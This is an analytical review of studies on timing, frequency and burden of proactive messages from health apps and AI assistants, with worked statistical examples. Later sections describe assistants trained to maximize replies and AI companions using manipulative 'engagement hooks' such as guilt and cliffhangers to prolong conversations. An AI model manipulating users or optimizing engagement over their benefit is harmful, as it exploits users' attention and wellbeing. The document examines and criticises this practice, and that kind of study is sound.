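Field studies usually measure receptivity by whether a person responds, how quickly, and whether they then engage with the content. Künzler and colleagues used such measures with 189 people in German-speaking Switzerland. For six weeks, a chatbot called Ally sent them messages about walking more. The messages arrived at random times within set windows, such as 8 to 10 a.m. for the day's step goal.

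Responses varied with the day and time, location, physical activity, phone use and battery level. They also varied with people's age, personality and type of phone. Earlier studies disagreed about some of these factors, including time of day and location, possibly because many of the studies were small and recruited similar people, such as students.

Künzler and colleagues then trained models to predict who would respond and when. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of predicted responses that occurred with the share of actual responses that the model predicted. The best model scored up to 77 percent higher than random guesses that accounted for how common responses were. This is a relative gain over a weak baseline, so if guessing scored 0.30, the model would have scored 0.53.

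The model that achieved the 77 percent gain also used information about the person, such as age and personality. With information about the moment alone, the gain was 50 percent. So part of the gain came from identifying people who tend to respond, which is little help in choosing between two moments for the same person.

Predicting past responses is also easier than improving future ones. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (Mishra, Künzler and colleagues, 2020) tested the models in live use with 83 people over three weeks. For each message, the app chose at random whether to send it at a random time or at a time picked by a static model trained on the Swiss data. After the first seven days, the app could also choose an adaptive model that kept learning from each person's responses. Each person received messages timed in different ways, so the researchers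 could compare the same person's responses across methods.

In the best of several results, the models increased receptivity by 40 percent compared with random times. This is also a relative figure, so if people responded to 30 percent of messages sent at random times, they would respond to 42 percent of those sent at times the model chose. Over the three weeks, receptivity fell for randomly timed messages, held steady with the static model, and rose with the adaptive one.

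Morrison and colleagues found no such gain in an earlier trial of a stress-management app. According to Künzler and colleagues, the trial assigned 77 people to three groups, and people whose notifications were timed by a model responded about as often as people who got one every day. Mishra and colleagues attribute this result to less useful sensor data and too little training data for each person. They also cite a study of general phone notifications with more than 680,000 users, in which people responded up to 49 percent faster when notifications arrived at a break between physical activities.

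Together these studies are good evidence that software can find moments when people are more likely to respond. But the 40 percent gain was in responses, and it doesn't show that the better-timed messages got anyone to walk further.

### Coding assistants that interrupt

Proactive AI is convenient to test in programming because the software can detect what the user is working on. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added unrequested suggestions about code quality to a commercial code editor. Fifteen professional developers used it for five days during their normal work, and the software offered help 229 times, at three kinds of moment.

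Developers accepted 52 percent of the 155 offers that came just after a commit, when a programmer saves a finished piece of work to the project's history. They accepted 46 percent of the 35 offers that followed a vague request to the AI. They accepted 31 percent and actively dismissed 62 percent of the 39 offers that came after they had turned down an edit by the AI. Kuo and colleagues conclude that offers work best between tasks and are disruptive in the middle of one.

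That is plausible, and it fits older research on interruptions, but the study can't separate the effect of the moment from the effects of other differences. The software always made an offer when one of these events occurred, so the offers were not randomized. Someone who has just rejected an AI's edit may be tired of the AI rather than absorbed in the task. Offers after a commit also proposed something different, a review of finished work, and they appeared in a different part of the screen. With only 35 vague requests, chance could easily produce the difference between 52 and 46 percent.

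Acceptance rates stayed stable over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that developers didn't tire of the offers. However, the number of computers in use fell from 18 to 8. If the developers who tired of the offers stopped using the editor, the acceptance rate could have stayed stable anyway.

The study's other main result is that developers took 45 seconds to respond to suggestions in chats that the software had started, compared with 101 seconds in chats they had started themselves. These times cover only suggestions that developers accepted or copied, not those they rejected. Example snippets, which take more work to adapt, also made up 42 percent of the suggestions in chats that developers started, compared with 15 percent in the others. The researchers used a statistical test for paired data, although they had 33 chats of one kind and 50 of the other and drew random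 subsets to equalize them. The result is therefore weak evidence that good timing makes suggestions easier to understand.

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized study with 65 students. Each student programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, in random order. The standard proactive version waited to make a suggestion until the student had been idle for five seconds and at least 20 seconds had passed since its last suggestion. It also offered help immediately when code produced an error.

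| Version | Wait between suggestions | Suggestions at a time | Gain in tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 seconds | 3 | 18% | 90% |
| Standard, with preview of edits | 20 seconds | 3 | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | 5 seconds | 5 | 12% | 47% |

All three versions significantly increased the share of tests that the students' code passed. But some of the gain may come from the proactive assistants' access to the students' code, which the ordinary assistant couldn't see. Students complained that the ordinary assistant lacked context. A fairer test of proactivity would let it read the code too.

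Students' productivity and their opinion of the assistant differed more clearly with the persistent version. They got more done with it than with ordinary chat, yet fewer than half preferred it, and some called it distracting or annoying. Chen and colleagues shortened the wait, showed more suggestions and removed some of the model's instructions all at once, so we can't tell whether bad timing or another change annoyed people.

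### Sensing strain and giving users control

An assistant could also time its help by detecting when someone is struggling. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, had 32 people answer factual questions while software tracked their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin, which changes with arousal. When the software classified a person as needing help, a language model offered an explanation. For comparison, each person also received help at random times and at times adjusted to avoid the moments when they seemed to need it.

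Compared with these control conditions, well-timed help raised the share of correct answers from 41 to 62 percent. That is a gain of 21 percentage points, not 21 percent as the paper's abstract has it, or about half again as many correct answers. The software also missed 23 percent of moments of need instead of 51 percent. Accuracy is better evidence than a response rate because people presumably want correct answers. But explaining a turbocharger nearly gives away the answer to a question about how one works, so the gain may come more from getting answers in time than from relieving strain.

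Liu and colleagues also point out that in earlier survey research, often fewer than 10 percent of people used optional explanations, even when they had misunderstood the question. An assistant that waits for a request can therefore leave many people without the help they need.

Another option is to let people set the timing themselves. In Luo, Caetano and colleagues' *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), 66 people solved sliding-block puzzles and paid from a small budget for both time and help. With one method, they pressed a button when they wanted the computer to make some moves. With the other, they set a timer before each puzzle, and the computer stepped in once they had been inactive for that long, such as ten seconds. They did about equally well with both methods but viewed the computer more positively when they used the timer. Since the timer ran only while they were idle,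 the computer rarely had much to interrupt. The study didn't test software that chose the moment itself, so it can't show whether people's own settings work better than a good prediction.

Luo and colleagues cite *Need Help?* as evidence that proactive assistants can improve both productivity and user experience. Two of its three versions did both, but the persistent version shows that the improvement in user experience can easily disappear.

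People may not want suggestions even when they have nothing to do. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Truong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use AI agents daily about the minutes they spend waiting for an agent to finish. The interviewees wanted help that stayed in the background until they turned to it, and one said that "not every window of time needs to be filled with a system". The team then built a side panel with suggestions and tested it with 16 people. The panel helped them stay focused on their task but also increased their mental workload, particularly when suggestions came too often or were for steps too far ahead.

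### When the prompt arrives after the event

Some messages are useful only before a particular event. Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, sends prompts to encourage good toothbrushing. Its electronic toothbrush uploads data only when the user docks it, so the app can't detect brushing as it happens and has to schedule each prompt in advance. In its first trial, the app used the brushing times people gave when they enrolled and never updated them.

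Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, checked how well this worked for 69 participants over 70 days. The app sent 3,319 prompts, each scheduled within a half-day window. About 860 came after the person had brushed, about 950 came before, and about 1,510 fell in windows with no recorded brushing. Brushing came first in 47.6 percent of the 1,808 windows that had both a prompt and recorded brushing. The prompts that came before brushing were early by an average of 2.2 hours.

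Sending every prompt earlier would make fewer of them late, but people with regular habits would then get theirs long before they needed them. Gazi, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *SigmaScheduling*, proposed adjusting the lead time to how predictable each person is:

scheduled time = predicted time + c × σ

Here σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, expressed as a standard deviation, and c is a negative number that the designer chooses. Suppose two people are both likely to brush at about 8:00, the first with a σ of 20 minutes and the second with a σ of two hours. With c at −1.5, the app schedules their prompts for 7:30 and 5:00. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each prompt has a 93 percent chance of coming before the brushing. A prompt scheduled one hour ahead for everyone would come before the brushing almost every time for the first person, but only 69 percent of the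 time for the second.

Gazi and colleagues tested the formula on data from 68 participants in the first trial, using only brushing that no prompt had preceded. Their target was for at least 80 percent of a person's brushings to come after the scheduled time. With an average lead of about 4.5 hours, a fixed interval met this target for about 85 percent of participants, and SigmaScheduling met it for about 95 percent. SigmaScheduling's advantage grew as they raised the target. With predictions from a statistical model and a target of only two thirds of brushings, the fixed interval did slightly better, because most people were fairly regular.

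A lead of 4.5 hours is long for a reminder meant to come just before brushing, so Gullapalli and colleagues used a stricter measure, which counts a scheduled time as good only if brushing follows within a set number of hours. With a three-hour limit, the times people gave at enrollment were good for 43 percent of brushings. Moving them an hour earlier added 4 percentage points. Predicting each person's brushing time from recent behavior and subtracting a fixed lead raised the figure to 54 percent, while subtracting a multiple of the prediction's uncertainty gave 52 percent. The two methods did not differ significantly, so most of the gain on this measure came from tracking people's recent habits rather than adjusting for uncertainty. A simple linear model predicted brushing times better than a decision tree or a neural network.

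The researchers are now using the uncertainty-based method in a new trial. Among the first 20 people to finish, 59 percent of brushings came within three hours after the time the app had chosen, compared with 49 percent for the times participants had given at enrollment. This comparison may overstate how well the new method predicts brushing, because the app sent prompts at the times it had chosen, not at the enrollment times, and those prompts could have led people to brush soon afterward. The preliminary results also cover only timing, not whether people brushed better.

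AI assistants can run into the same problem. A user might schedule a ChatGPT task to send her a summary at 8 a.m., before she starts work. If she begins starting work at 7 a few months later, the summary will interrupt her. An assistant with access to her calendar or activity could detect the change without having to predict it from scratch.

### Learning who replies, not whom the message helps

Once a company can predict responses, an obvious next step is to train its assistant to get more of them. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the acceptances and dismissals in their study could serve as rewards for a future system that learns when to interrupt. *Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application* describes a running app that already treats responses this way. If a user taps a reminder or opens the app soon afterward, the researchers count that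 as positive feedback. If not, they assume the reminder came at the wrong moment.

That assumption confuses responding to a message with benefiting from it. A person may ignore a well-timed reminder because she is already putting on her running shoes, or tap on a useless one because she is bored. The invented figures below show what can go wrong with the job-search check-in.

| Moment | Replies to the check-in | Progress within a day, no message | Progress within a day, message | Effect |
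|---|---|---|---|---|
| At her desk, about to start anyway | 70% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Awake at 2 a.m. | 60% | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Avoiding the search after a rejection | 20% | 20% | 35% | +15 points |

Suppose each kind of moment occurs 100 times and the assistant may send 100 messages. If it has learned from replies, it writes to people at their desks, gets 70 replies and helps nobody. If it has learned from effects, it writes to people who are avoiding the search. It gets only 20 replies, but 15 more people make progress. With 200 messages, the assistant that maximizes replies would add the 2 a.m. moments. It would get 130 replies, but 10 fewer people would make progress than if it had sent nothing.

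The same error occurs between people. Some users answer nearly everything, and the gap between the 77 and 50 percent gains in the Swiss study suggests how useful information about who they are can be for prediction. A model with this information can raise its response rate by messaging those users more often. People who seldom reply then get fewer messages, including any that would have helped them. The error is also hard to detect, because an assistant that stops messaging someone in the mornings gets no data showing that she has changed jobs and is now free then.

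To learn whom its messages help, an assistant has to randomize some of its decisions to send them and compare outcomes with and without a message in each context. This takes much more data than counting replies, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to count replies instead. With the figures in the table, about 12 messages of each kind would be enough to tell a 70 percent reply rate from a 20 percent one. Detecting the 15-point effect on people who are avoiding the search would take about 270 randomized moments in that context, and smaller effects would take far more.

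Predicting receptivity is still useful once a company knows that a message helps. If a check-in would help someone at any time on the afternoon after a rejection, the assistant might as well send it when they are likely to read it. But in the 2 a.m. conversation, better predictions would only help the assistant keep people awake.

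## Carryover and burden: what repeated contact does

An assistant that could always predict when its user would reply could still send too many messages, because each message may change how the next one works. Carryover is a lasting effect of an earlier action that changes later outcomes or the effects of later actions. It can be good, as when a few check-ins start a habit, or bad, as when the fifth check-in of the week makes a user tired of all of them. Nearly all the evidence here comes from health apps, so it shows how to measure carryover but not how much of it an AI assistant causes.

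### Four processes that look alike

Suppose a check-in raises the share of users who search for jobs within the next hour by 8 percentage points in the first week but by only 2 points in the fourth. At least four processes could explain the decline.

| Process | What happens | Job searching when no message comes | What else the data would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting benefit | Earlier check-ins have built a habit, so another one adds little | Higher than among people who never get check-ins | Users keep searching if the check-ins stop |
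| Habituation | Users stop noticing the check-ins | About the same | Users open fewer of them, and the effect returns after a break |
| Burden | Users notice the check-ins and resent them | The same or lower | Annoyance ratings, dismissals and muting increase |
| Lower availability | The users whom check-ins help are available less often | Hard to judge from available moments alone | Fewer moments are available, but the effect on each user stays the same |

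Burden is the attention and effort that contact demands of a person, and the annoyance or loss of control it causes. Qian and colleagues distinguish it from habituation in their tutorial. An irritated person may abandon an app, while a habituated one responds less and less to frequent notifications and may eventually stop noticing them. The two need different remedies, because a new sound or wording might revive the response of someone who has stopped noticing but would probably annoy someone who has noticed every message.

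HeartSteps shows how hard it can be to tell these processes apart. Qian suggests two reasons why later suggestions seemed to do less for long-term activity than early ones. Some people may have formed a habit and no longer needed prompting, and others may have lost interest because of message fatigue. Both produce the same declining curve, although habit would be a success and fatigue a failure. If habit were the reason, people should also have walked more when they received no suggestion. But HeartSteps had no group without suggestions for comparison, and changes in the weather or in people's enthusiasm for a new wristband could also have affected how much they walked from week to week.

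Bad timing can look like habituation too. Gullapalli and colleagues found that many Oralytics prompts arrived after people had already brushed their teeth. If people's routines drift away from a fixed prompt schedule, they will respond less to the prompts even if they notice and welcome every one.

### A trial without a washout

When a drug trial gives each patient two treatments in turn, researchers often leave a gap, called a washout, for the first drug to clear the body. A micro-randomized trial has no such gap. The check-in trial randomizes users again after two and a half hours, when they may still feel motivated or annoyed by the previous message.

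The trial's estimate averages over these earlier messages, so it is specific to the message frequency used in the trial. At another frequency, the same message could even have the opposite effect.

Qian illustrates this with a simple model of burden. Each message adds b to the final outcome, but each pair of messages at consecutive decision points subtracts a:

outcome = baseline + b × (number of messages) − a × (number of consecutive pairs)

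If the trial sends messages with probability p, any given message has a p chance of following another message and a p chance of preceding one. Each of those pairs costs a, so the average effect of a message is

b − 2ap

except at the first and last decision points, which have only one neighbor. Take b = 10 and a = 8, and a user who is available at 112 decision points in a row.

| Probability of sending | Expected messages | Average effect of one message | Expected total gain over no messages |
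|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22 | 6.8 | 188 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 2.0 | 338 |
| 0.625 | 70 | 0 | 353 |
| 0.7 | 78 | −1.2 | 349 |

The average effect changes sign at a message frequency of 0.625. Two teams could test the same message on identical users, one at 0.2 and the other at 0.7, and reach opposite conclusions about whether it helps, each correct for its own trial. A company that tests its assistant at a low frequency and then releases a version that writes more often can't assume that the result still applies.

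A negative effect means that users would do better with somewhat fewer messages, not that the company should stop sending them. At a sending probability of 0.7, each message does slightly more harm than good on average, but users are still 349 points better off than with no messages at all. In this model, the best constant probability is the one at which the average effect reaches zero.

The spacing of messages can matter more than their total number. Sending a message at every second decision point also produces 56 messages but no consecutive pairs, so the gain is 560 instead of 338, a difference that can't be seen from the average effect of 2.0.

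Real burden is unlikely to be this simple. It may build up over a week and depend on what the messages say, and one useful message might make up for several useless ones.

### Designs that measure carryover

Another approach is to measure effects further ahead. *Causal Effect Estimation and Optimal Dose Suggestions in Mobile Health* (2020) defines a lag-k treatment effect. This is the effect of changing one decision on the outcome k steps later, averaged over the treatments in between. A lag of 1 gives the ordinary proximal effect. Suppose a check-in at 9:00 raises the share of users who search for jobs in the next hour by 8 percentage points, lowers the share after the 11:30 decision point by 3 points and after 14:00 by 1 point, and has no effect after that. A hundred check-ins then produce a net gain of four job-search sessions, half the eight that the proximal effect alone would suggest.

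Researchers can estimate lagged effects from the same records by using a later outcome. But adding up the effects at several lags also adds up their noise. If the outcomes after all five of a day's decision points are equally noisy and unrelated to each other, detecting a given total effect takes about five times as many users as detecting an effect of the same size on one outcome, or 140 instead of 28 in the check-in trial.

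Researchers can also use the recent dose, meaning how many messages a person has just received, as a moderator. In Qian's model with p at 0.5, a message that follows silence has an average effect of 6, while one that follows another message has an effect of −2. The overall average of 2 hides this difference, which is a good reason never to send two in a row. A difference by recent dose is stronger evidence than the difference by location in HeartSteps, because researchers randomize the earlier messages but not where people are. But if the first message leads annoyed users to mute the assistant, those still available for the second are the more tolerant ones, so the harm will look smaller than it is.

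Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, analyzed dose in the original HeartSteps data. After a higher recent dose, suggestions appeared to have a smaller immediate effect, and people later walked less. This is evidence of carryover, but it isn't conclusive. Everyone's dose starts at zero and rises mostly in the first week, so a high dose partly reflects being later in the study, when suggestions may work less well for other reasons. The researchers also tried several definitions of dose, and dose clearly mattered only under those that gave considerable weight to older suggestions.

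A third design randomizes longer periods. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* describes the Intern Health Study, which randomly assigned each week of a doctor's internship to notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or to no notifications. In a week with notifications, the software sent one each day with probability 0.5, for an average of 3.5 a week. The researchers randomized by week because they wanted to change behavior over days rather than hours, and because they doubted that a single notification would make much difference to someone as busy as an intern.

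Comparing whole weeks captures anything that builds up within a week, including irritation, but it leaves fewer draws. A 28-day trial of check-ins would have four per user instead of 112. Effects can also spill over from one week to the next. Analysts can check for this by comparing quiet weeks that follow a quiet week with those that follow a week of messages.

Breaks between sessions can distort a trial's results. A pilot of the Precious app, *Biofeedback and Digitalized Motivational Interviewing to Increase Daily Physical Activity*, ran small trials within individual people. Because the schedule was random, several participants went 14 days between two sessions of one of the treatments. The researchers thought such gaps might make people less likely to tire of the app. If so, a trial with many random gaps will underestimate how tired people get of a product used without breaks. The researchers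 also concluded that trials within one person work best for treatments that act quickly and have limited carryover, which may rule out many things an assistant does.

The most direct way to study frequency is to randomize people to different frequencies. A small 120-day study did this with BariFit, an app for people who have had weight-loss surgery. According to Qian and colleagues, half the participants were to get a step goal by text every morning, and the other half were to have one day off a week on average. The outcome was each person's average daily steps over the whole study. The researchers randomized each person to a schedule only once because they wanted to compare the two schedules over the full 120 days, not on single mornings. They still randomized other messages, such as reminders to record meals, from day to day.

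The check-in trial could do the same by assigning each user a check-in probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7 and then making the usual draw at each decision point. Comparing the three groups would show which frequency leaves users best off. The draws within each group would let us estimate the effect of a single message at that frequency, and so how the effect changes with frequency. The trial could also include a group that gets a check-in at every second decision point, since that schedule did best in Qian's model.

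### Measuring burden

People who find an assistant burdensome may say so, silence it, delete it or put up with it. No single measure captures all of these.

A brief rating is the only way to measure the burden on people who put up with bad messages. Every evening, the assistant could ask all users, including those who got no messages that day, to rate from 1 to 7 how much it got in their way. The main weakness is that the most annoyed users are probably the first to stop answering.

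Dismissals are easy to record but hard to interpret. A user may swipe away a reminder because it irritates her, or because she has read it and is about to act on it. Like replies, dismissals can't be used to compare sending a message with sending none, but they can help researchers compare users who receive messages at different frequencies, or the first message of the day with the fourth.

Muting has a clearer meaning, and researchers can also record it when the assistant stays silent. HeartSteps let people turn off suggestions for 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours, and the length they choose is some indication of how annoyed they are. In the check-in trial, a user who mutes the assistant for eight hours just after 9:00 misses three decision points, while one who mutes it for an hour misses none. But muting is rare, so detecting a change takes a lot of data. If 1 percent of users mute the assistant before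 the next decision point when it stays silent, and 1.5 percent when it sends a check-in, a trial needs about 15,500 draws to detect the difference. That is roughly 140 users with 112 draws each, or five times as many as the trial needs for its main outcome.

Deletion is even rarer, and it removes the user from later draws. Researchers therefore learn more by comparing deletion rates between groups of people than between moments.

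The last measure is the time it takes to resume work. If a message arrives while the user is writing, software can record how long she takes to start typing in the same document again. It can record the same interval at silent moments, when it may be only a few seconds. This measure picks up delays the user may not notice, such as when she reads a message for 20 seconds and then spends ten minutes on something else. But like minutes of focused work, it counts a useful interruption as a harm.

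### When the survey is part of the burden

Asking people how burdened they feel also interrupts them. In the StayWell trial that Figueroa and colleagues analyzed, participants got a text asking about their mood even on days when the program sent no coping message. The trial therefore compared two contacts with one and did not test the effect of one contact against none.

SARA, an app for young people who had recently engaged in binge drinking or used marijuana, asked users to complete a survey every day. Its researchers ran a 30-day micro-randomized trial of ways to keep people answering. One was an extra notification at 4 p.m., two hours before the survey opened, with song lyrics or a celebrity quote. This is a reasonable way to try to get more data, but it increases the number of messages people receive.

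In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat a survey as an action that has its own delayed negative effect. Their algorithm uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step, it first decides whether to survey the user about something it can't observe, such as how committed they currently are to being active. It then decides, with or without an answer, whether to send a nudge.

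A survey answer improves the algorithm's general model of how people respond and helps it choose the right action at that moment. The first benefit shrinks as the algorithm collects more data, but the second may not, because a person's commitment keeps changing in ways that nobody can fully predict. Gao and colleagues contrast this with a case in which only the reward is hidden, where the algorithm can gradually stop asking as its estimates improve. An assistant that relies on its user's current mood may therefore never be able to stop sending surveys, and has to keep weighing the value of each answer against the burden of asking.

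Trial designers can randomize survey prompts in the same way. In the check-in trial, the assistant could ask for a rating with probability 0.2 at each decision point, independently of whether it sends a check-in. A user who is always available would get one rating request a day on average. Researchers could then estimate whether these requests lead people to mute the assistant and whether they change the effect of the check-ins.

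### What trials of frequency have found

The stress-management trial with 77 people, which found no gain from sensor-based timing, also tested frequency by sending one of its three groups only occasional notifications. *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications* reports that the other two groups viewed more notifications than the occasional group, by 0.47 standard deviations with sensor-based timing and 0.44 with daily notifications. They also acted on more of them, by 0.50 and 0.43 standard deviations.

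These gains are less impressive than they sound because people who receive more notifications have more to view. The percentage of notifications viewed and use of the app did not differ meaningfully between groups. The researchers concluded that frequent notifications may expose people to more of the app's content without putting them off. That is a fair conclusion for about one notification a day. But with only about 26 people in each group, the margin of error on each difference is around half a standard deviation, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate drop in use. It also provides little evidence about an assistant that writes several times a day.

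Facebook's year-long experiment suggests the opposite, since fewer notifications eventually led to more use. However, it too measured product use rather than people's well-being.

No published trial appears to have randomized how often a general-purpose assistant contacts people over days or weeks. The closest evidence on AI assistants comes from Chen and colleagues' coding study, in which the version that interrupted most often was much less popular. However, that version also differed in other ways, and each student used it for just 20 minutes.

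The protocol *Factors Associated With Trial Completion and Adherence in App-Based N-of-1 Trials* describes a planned study that will randomly assign half the participants to light notifications (two reminders a day) and half to moderate notifications. It will also assign them to take part for 5, 15 or 27 days. The results could show whether extra reminders help people finish a short study but make them more likely to drop out of a long one. However, only 20 percent of participants will be in the 27-day version, where fatigue has the most time to build up.

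### How an algorithm learns to send too much

If an assistant learns from experience, how often it sends messages will depend on what its designers count as success. Suppose that in Qian's model, sending two messages in a row reduces only the second one's effect. A message after silence is then worth 10, and a message right after another is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Because both values are positive, an algorithm that maximizes only the immediate effect sends a message at every opportunity. Over 112 decision points it gains 232, compared with 560 for an algorithm that skips every second one. It makes this mistake even with perfect estimates, because it ignores how much each message reduces the effect of the next.

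Rewarding a system for user replies makes the problem worse. Staying silent never earns a reply, so sending a message always has the higher expected reward, however unlikely the user is to answer. The system will stop only if its designers limit or penalize messages, or if the user mutes it.

Liao and colleagues warned in 2019 that algorithms focused on immediate rewards might send too many suggestions, and designed the algorithm for the second version of HeartSteps to avoid this. It keeps a running measure of each person's recent dose:

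new dose = 0.95 × old dose + 1 if the person has received any suggestion since the last decision point

The dose approaches 20 for someone who gets a suggestion at every decision point and averages about 10 for someone who gets one at half of them. With five decision points a day, a suggestion loses half its weight in just under three days. The dose also includes prompts to get up after sitting, because those can be a burden too. A similar measure for an AI assistant would have to count flight alerts, check-ins and survey questions together.

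Every night, the algorithm uses the dose to estimate how much a further suggestion would reduce future activity, and it uses that estimate as a threshold. It sends a suggestion with a probability equal to the chance that the immediate effect exceeds the threshold, but never below 0.1 or above 0.8. In an invented example, the algorithm estimates the immediate effect at 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Without the adjustment for future activity, the threshold would be zero and the chance of exceeding it would be 98 percent, so the algorithm would send a suggestion with the maximum probability of 0.8. If the recent dose raises the threshold to 0.08, the probability falls to 0.66.

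In simulations based on the 37 original HeartSteps participants, this algorithm earned a higher total reward than a standard one for 29 of them. The dose measure can't account for all of the improvement, because the new algorithm was also better protected against errors in its model of how much people walk without suggestions. The researchers had also programmed the simulated people to respond to dose.

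A pilot with eight people revealed two problems. One participant had been responding well to suggestions but began responding less around July 10. The algorithm didn't start reducing the probability of sending them until about July 16, some 30 decision points later. Another participant showed no sign of responding, yet the probability stayed between 0.2 and 0.4, enough for one or two suggestions on a day of full availability. Liao and colleagues thought this was probably too many and began revising the algorithm. Dose remained part of the design in the later trial with 91 users that *Did we personalize?* (2023) analyzes.

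Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, uses a simpler method. Its designers expected too little data from each person to learn the delayed cost of a prompt, so they set a cost in advance. In Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, the reward for each decision is

reward = brushing quality − cost of the prompt

Brushing quality is the number of seconds a person brushes, minus any seconds with too much pressure, up to a maximum of 180. The app is penalized only when it sends a prompt, and the penalty depends on the past week, with recent days counting more. One penalty applies if the person has been brushing well, for more than 111 seconds on average, and has received prompts at over half of recent decision points. Another applies if the person has received prompts at over 80 percent of them, however well they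 brush. Trella and colleagues planned to set both penalties at 100. Prompting someone who meets both conditions would therefore carry a penalty of 200 points, more than the maximum brushing quality of 180.

The researchers tested different penalties in simulated trials with 72 people and 140 decision points each. Simulated people who received too many prompts became less responsive, and recovered after a week if the app prompted them less. The algorithm with no penalty led to the worst brushing in every version of the simulation, both on average and among people who brushed poorly. The algorithms learned from brushing quality minus any penalty, but the researchers judged them all by brushing quality alone.

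This result depends heavily on the simulation's design. The simulated people tired of prompts under the same conditions that triggered the penalties. The brushing data came from just 13 people, none of whom had received any prompts, so the researchers had to assume how prompts would affect them. The simulations show that a penalty works if designers have correctly guessed when people tire of prompts, but they can't show whether that guess was right.

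*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from the real trial, based on 72 participants with usable data. The algorithm had learned that prompts were worth sending in the evening to people who brushed poorly, hadn't opened the app the day before and had received prompts at 20 percent of recent decision points. It had learned that prompts were not worth sending in the morning to people who brushed well, had opened the app the day before and had received prompts at 45 percent of recent decision points.

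To check whether these patterns were due to chance, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in the situation concerned. Both patterns held up. The algorithm had also seemed to learn that morning prompts helped poor brushers who had received prompts at 45 percent of recent decision points, but this third pattern often appeared in simulations where those prompts did nothing, so it could have been due to chance.

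The two situations that held up differ in time of day, brushing quality and app use as well as in recent prompts, so they don't establish that prompts work when people have had few of them. Good brushers also have less room to improve, however many prompts they have had. The algorithm was learning from a reward that included the penalties, so it may have withheld some prompts partly because of how its designers set those penalties. Setting them from evidence would require a trial that randomizes people to different prompt frequencies and measures how they fare.

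## Measuring the effect of prolonging a conversation

At 11:20 p.m., a user finishes a cover letter with the job-search assistant and says she has everything she needs. The assistant can wish her luck, offer to help her prepare for the interview, or suggest leaving the rest until tomorrow. The check-in trial can't show which reply is best for her, because it randomizes whether the assistant starts a conversation, not how it ends one. The evidence on how to end conversations comes from AI chatbots rather than health apps, but much of it concerns companion apps, which offer friendship or romance, and may not carry over to assistants that people use for work.

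### Why session length misleads

The check-in trial has five decision points a day whatever the assistant does, but within a conversation, the assistant's earlier replies determine which later decision points exist. Suppose the assistant says an ordinary goodbye to 100 users and asks another 100 a follow-up question. If 10 of the first group and 60 of the second reach a second stopping point, then 60 of the 70 users there were asked a question. An analysis that weights every stopping point equally will give the most weight to the users who are easiest to keep talking, because it counts them several times and everyone else once.

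Comparing long sessions with short ones doesn't measure the effect of prolonging a conversation, because people who are lonely or upset may talk for longer. Long conversations would then look harmful even if they had no effect, or helped a little.

Randomizing the assistant's replies removes this problem, but adjusting for session length can bring it back. In a hypothetical trial, half the users are distressed and half are content. The next day, distressed users rate their mood at 4 out of 10 and content users at 7, whatever the assistant does. Distressed users always have long sessions. Content users leave after an ordinary goodbye, but half of them stay for a long session if the assistant asks a question.

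| | Ordinary goodbye | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Content users with short sessions | 100 | 50 |
| Content users with long sessions | 0 | 50 |
| Distressed users with long sessions | 100 | 100 |
| Average mood, long sessions only | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Average mood, all users | 5.5 | 5.5 |

In the goodbye group, people with long sessions score 3 points lower on mood than people with short ones, even though session length has no effect on anyone's mood. Among long sessions, the question appears to raise mood by a point, because it led 50 content users to have long sessions. Now suppose that staying longer lowers those 50 users' mood by a point. Among long sessions, the question still looks better, at 4.7 compared with 4.0, although it has lowered the average for all users from 5.5 to 5.25. To avoid this error, the analyst has to compare everyone who got the question with everyone who got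 the goodbye, however long they stayed.

### Randomizing the reply at a stopping point

A trial of prolonging can randomize the assistant's reply at the first natural stopping point in each session, when the user says goodbye or when the assistant has finished what she asked for and she has requested nothing more. A trial that waited for a goodbye would leave out most sessions and over-represent the most engaged users. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 11.5 percent of conversations with Flourish, a well-being app, and in 23.2 percent with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, but in over half of the most engaged conversations.

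At the stopping point, the software randomly chooses one of three replies with equal probability. In the first, an ordinary goodbye, the assistant wishes the user luck and asks nothing. In the second, it asks a follow-up question that offers something related, such as interview practice. In the third, it suggests a break and says the rest can wait until morning, but leaves the user free to continue.

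The follow-up question and the goodbye need careful wording, or the trial will test the effect of manipulation instead of the effect of prolonging the conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives an AI judge a list of "engagement hooks" to look for, including cliffhangers, threads left open for next time, remarks that make users feel guilty for having been away, and telling users to come back anytime. Neither message should contain any of these.

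The trial should never randomize the reply to a user who mentions suicide, because that user needs help. It should also leave out questions the assistant must ask to finish a task, such as which of two dates to put on a form. It should skip anyone who has turned off the suggestions being tested, and it would be sensible to begin with adults.

The researchers also have to decide what the assistant does if the user keeps talking. If it returns to its normal behavior, the trial measures the effect of a single question. If it continues to ask a question after every answer, the trial measures the effect of a whole session of questions, which is closer to how some products work. In both cases the researchers randomize once per session, so prolonged sessions don't count extra.

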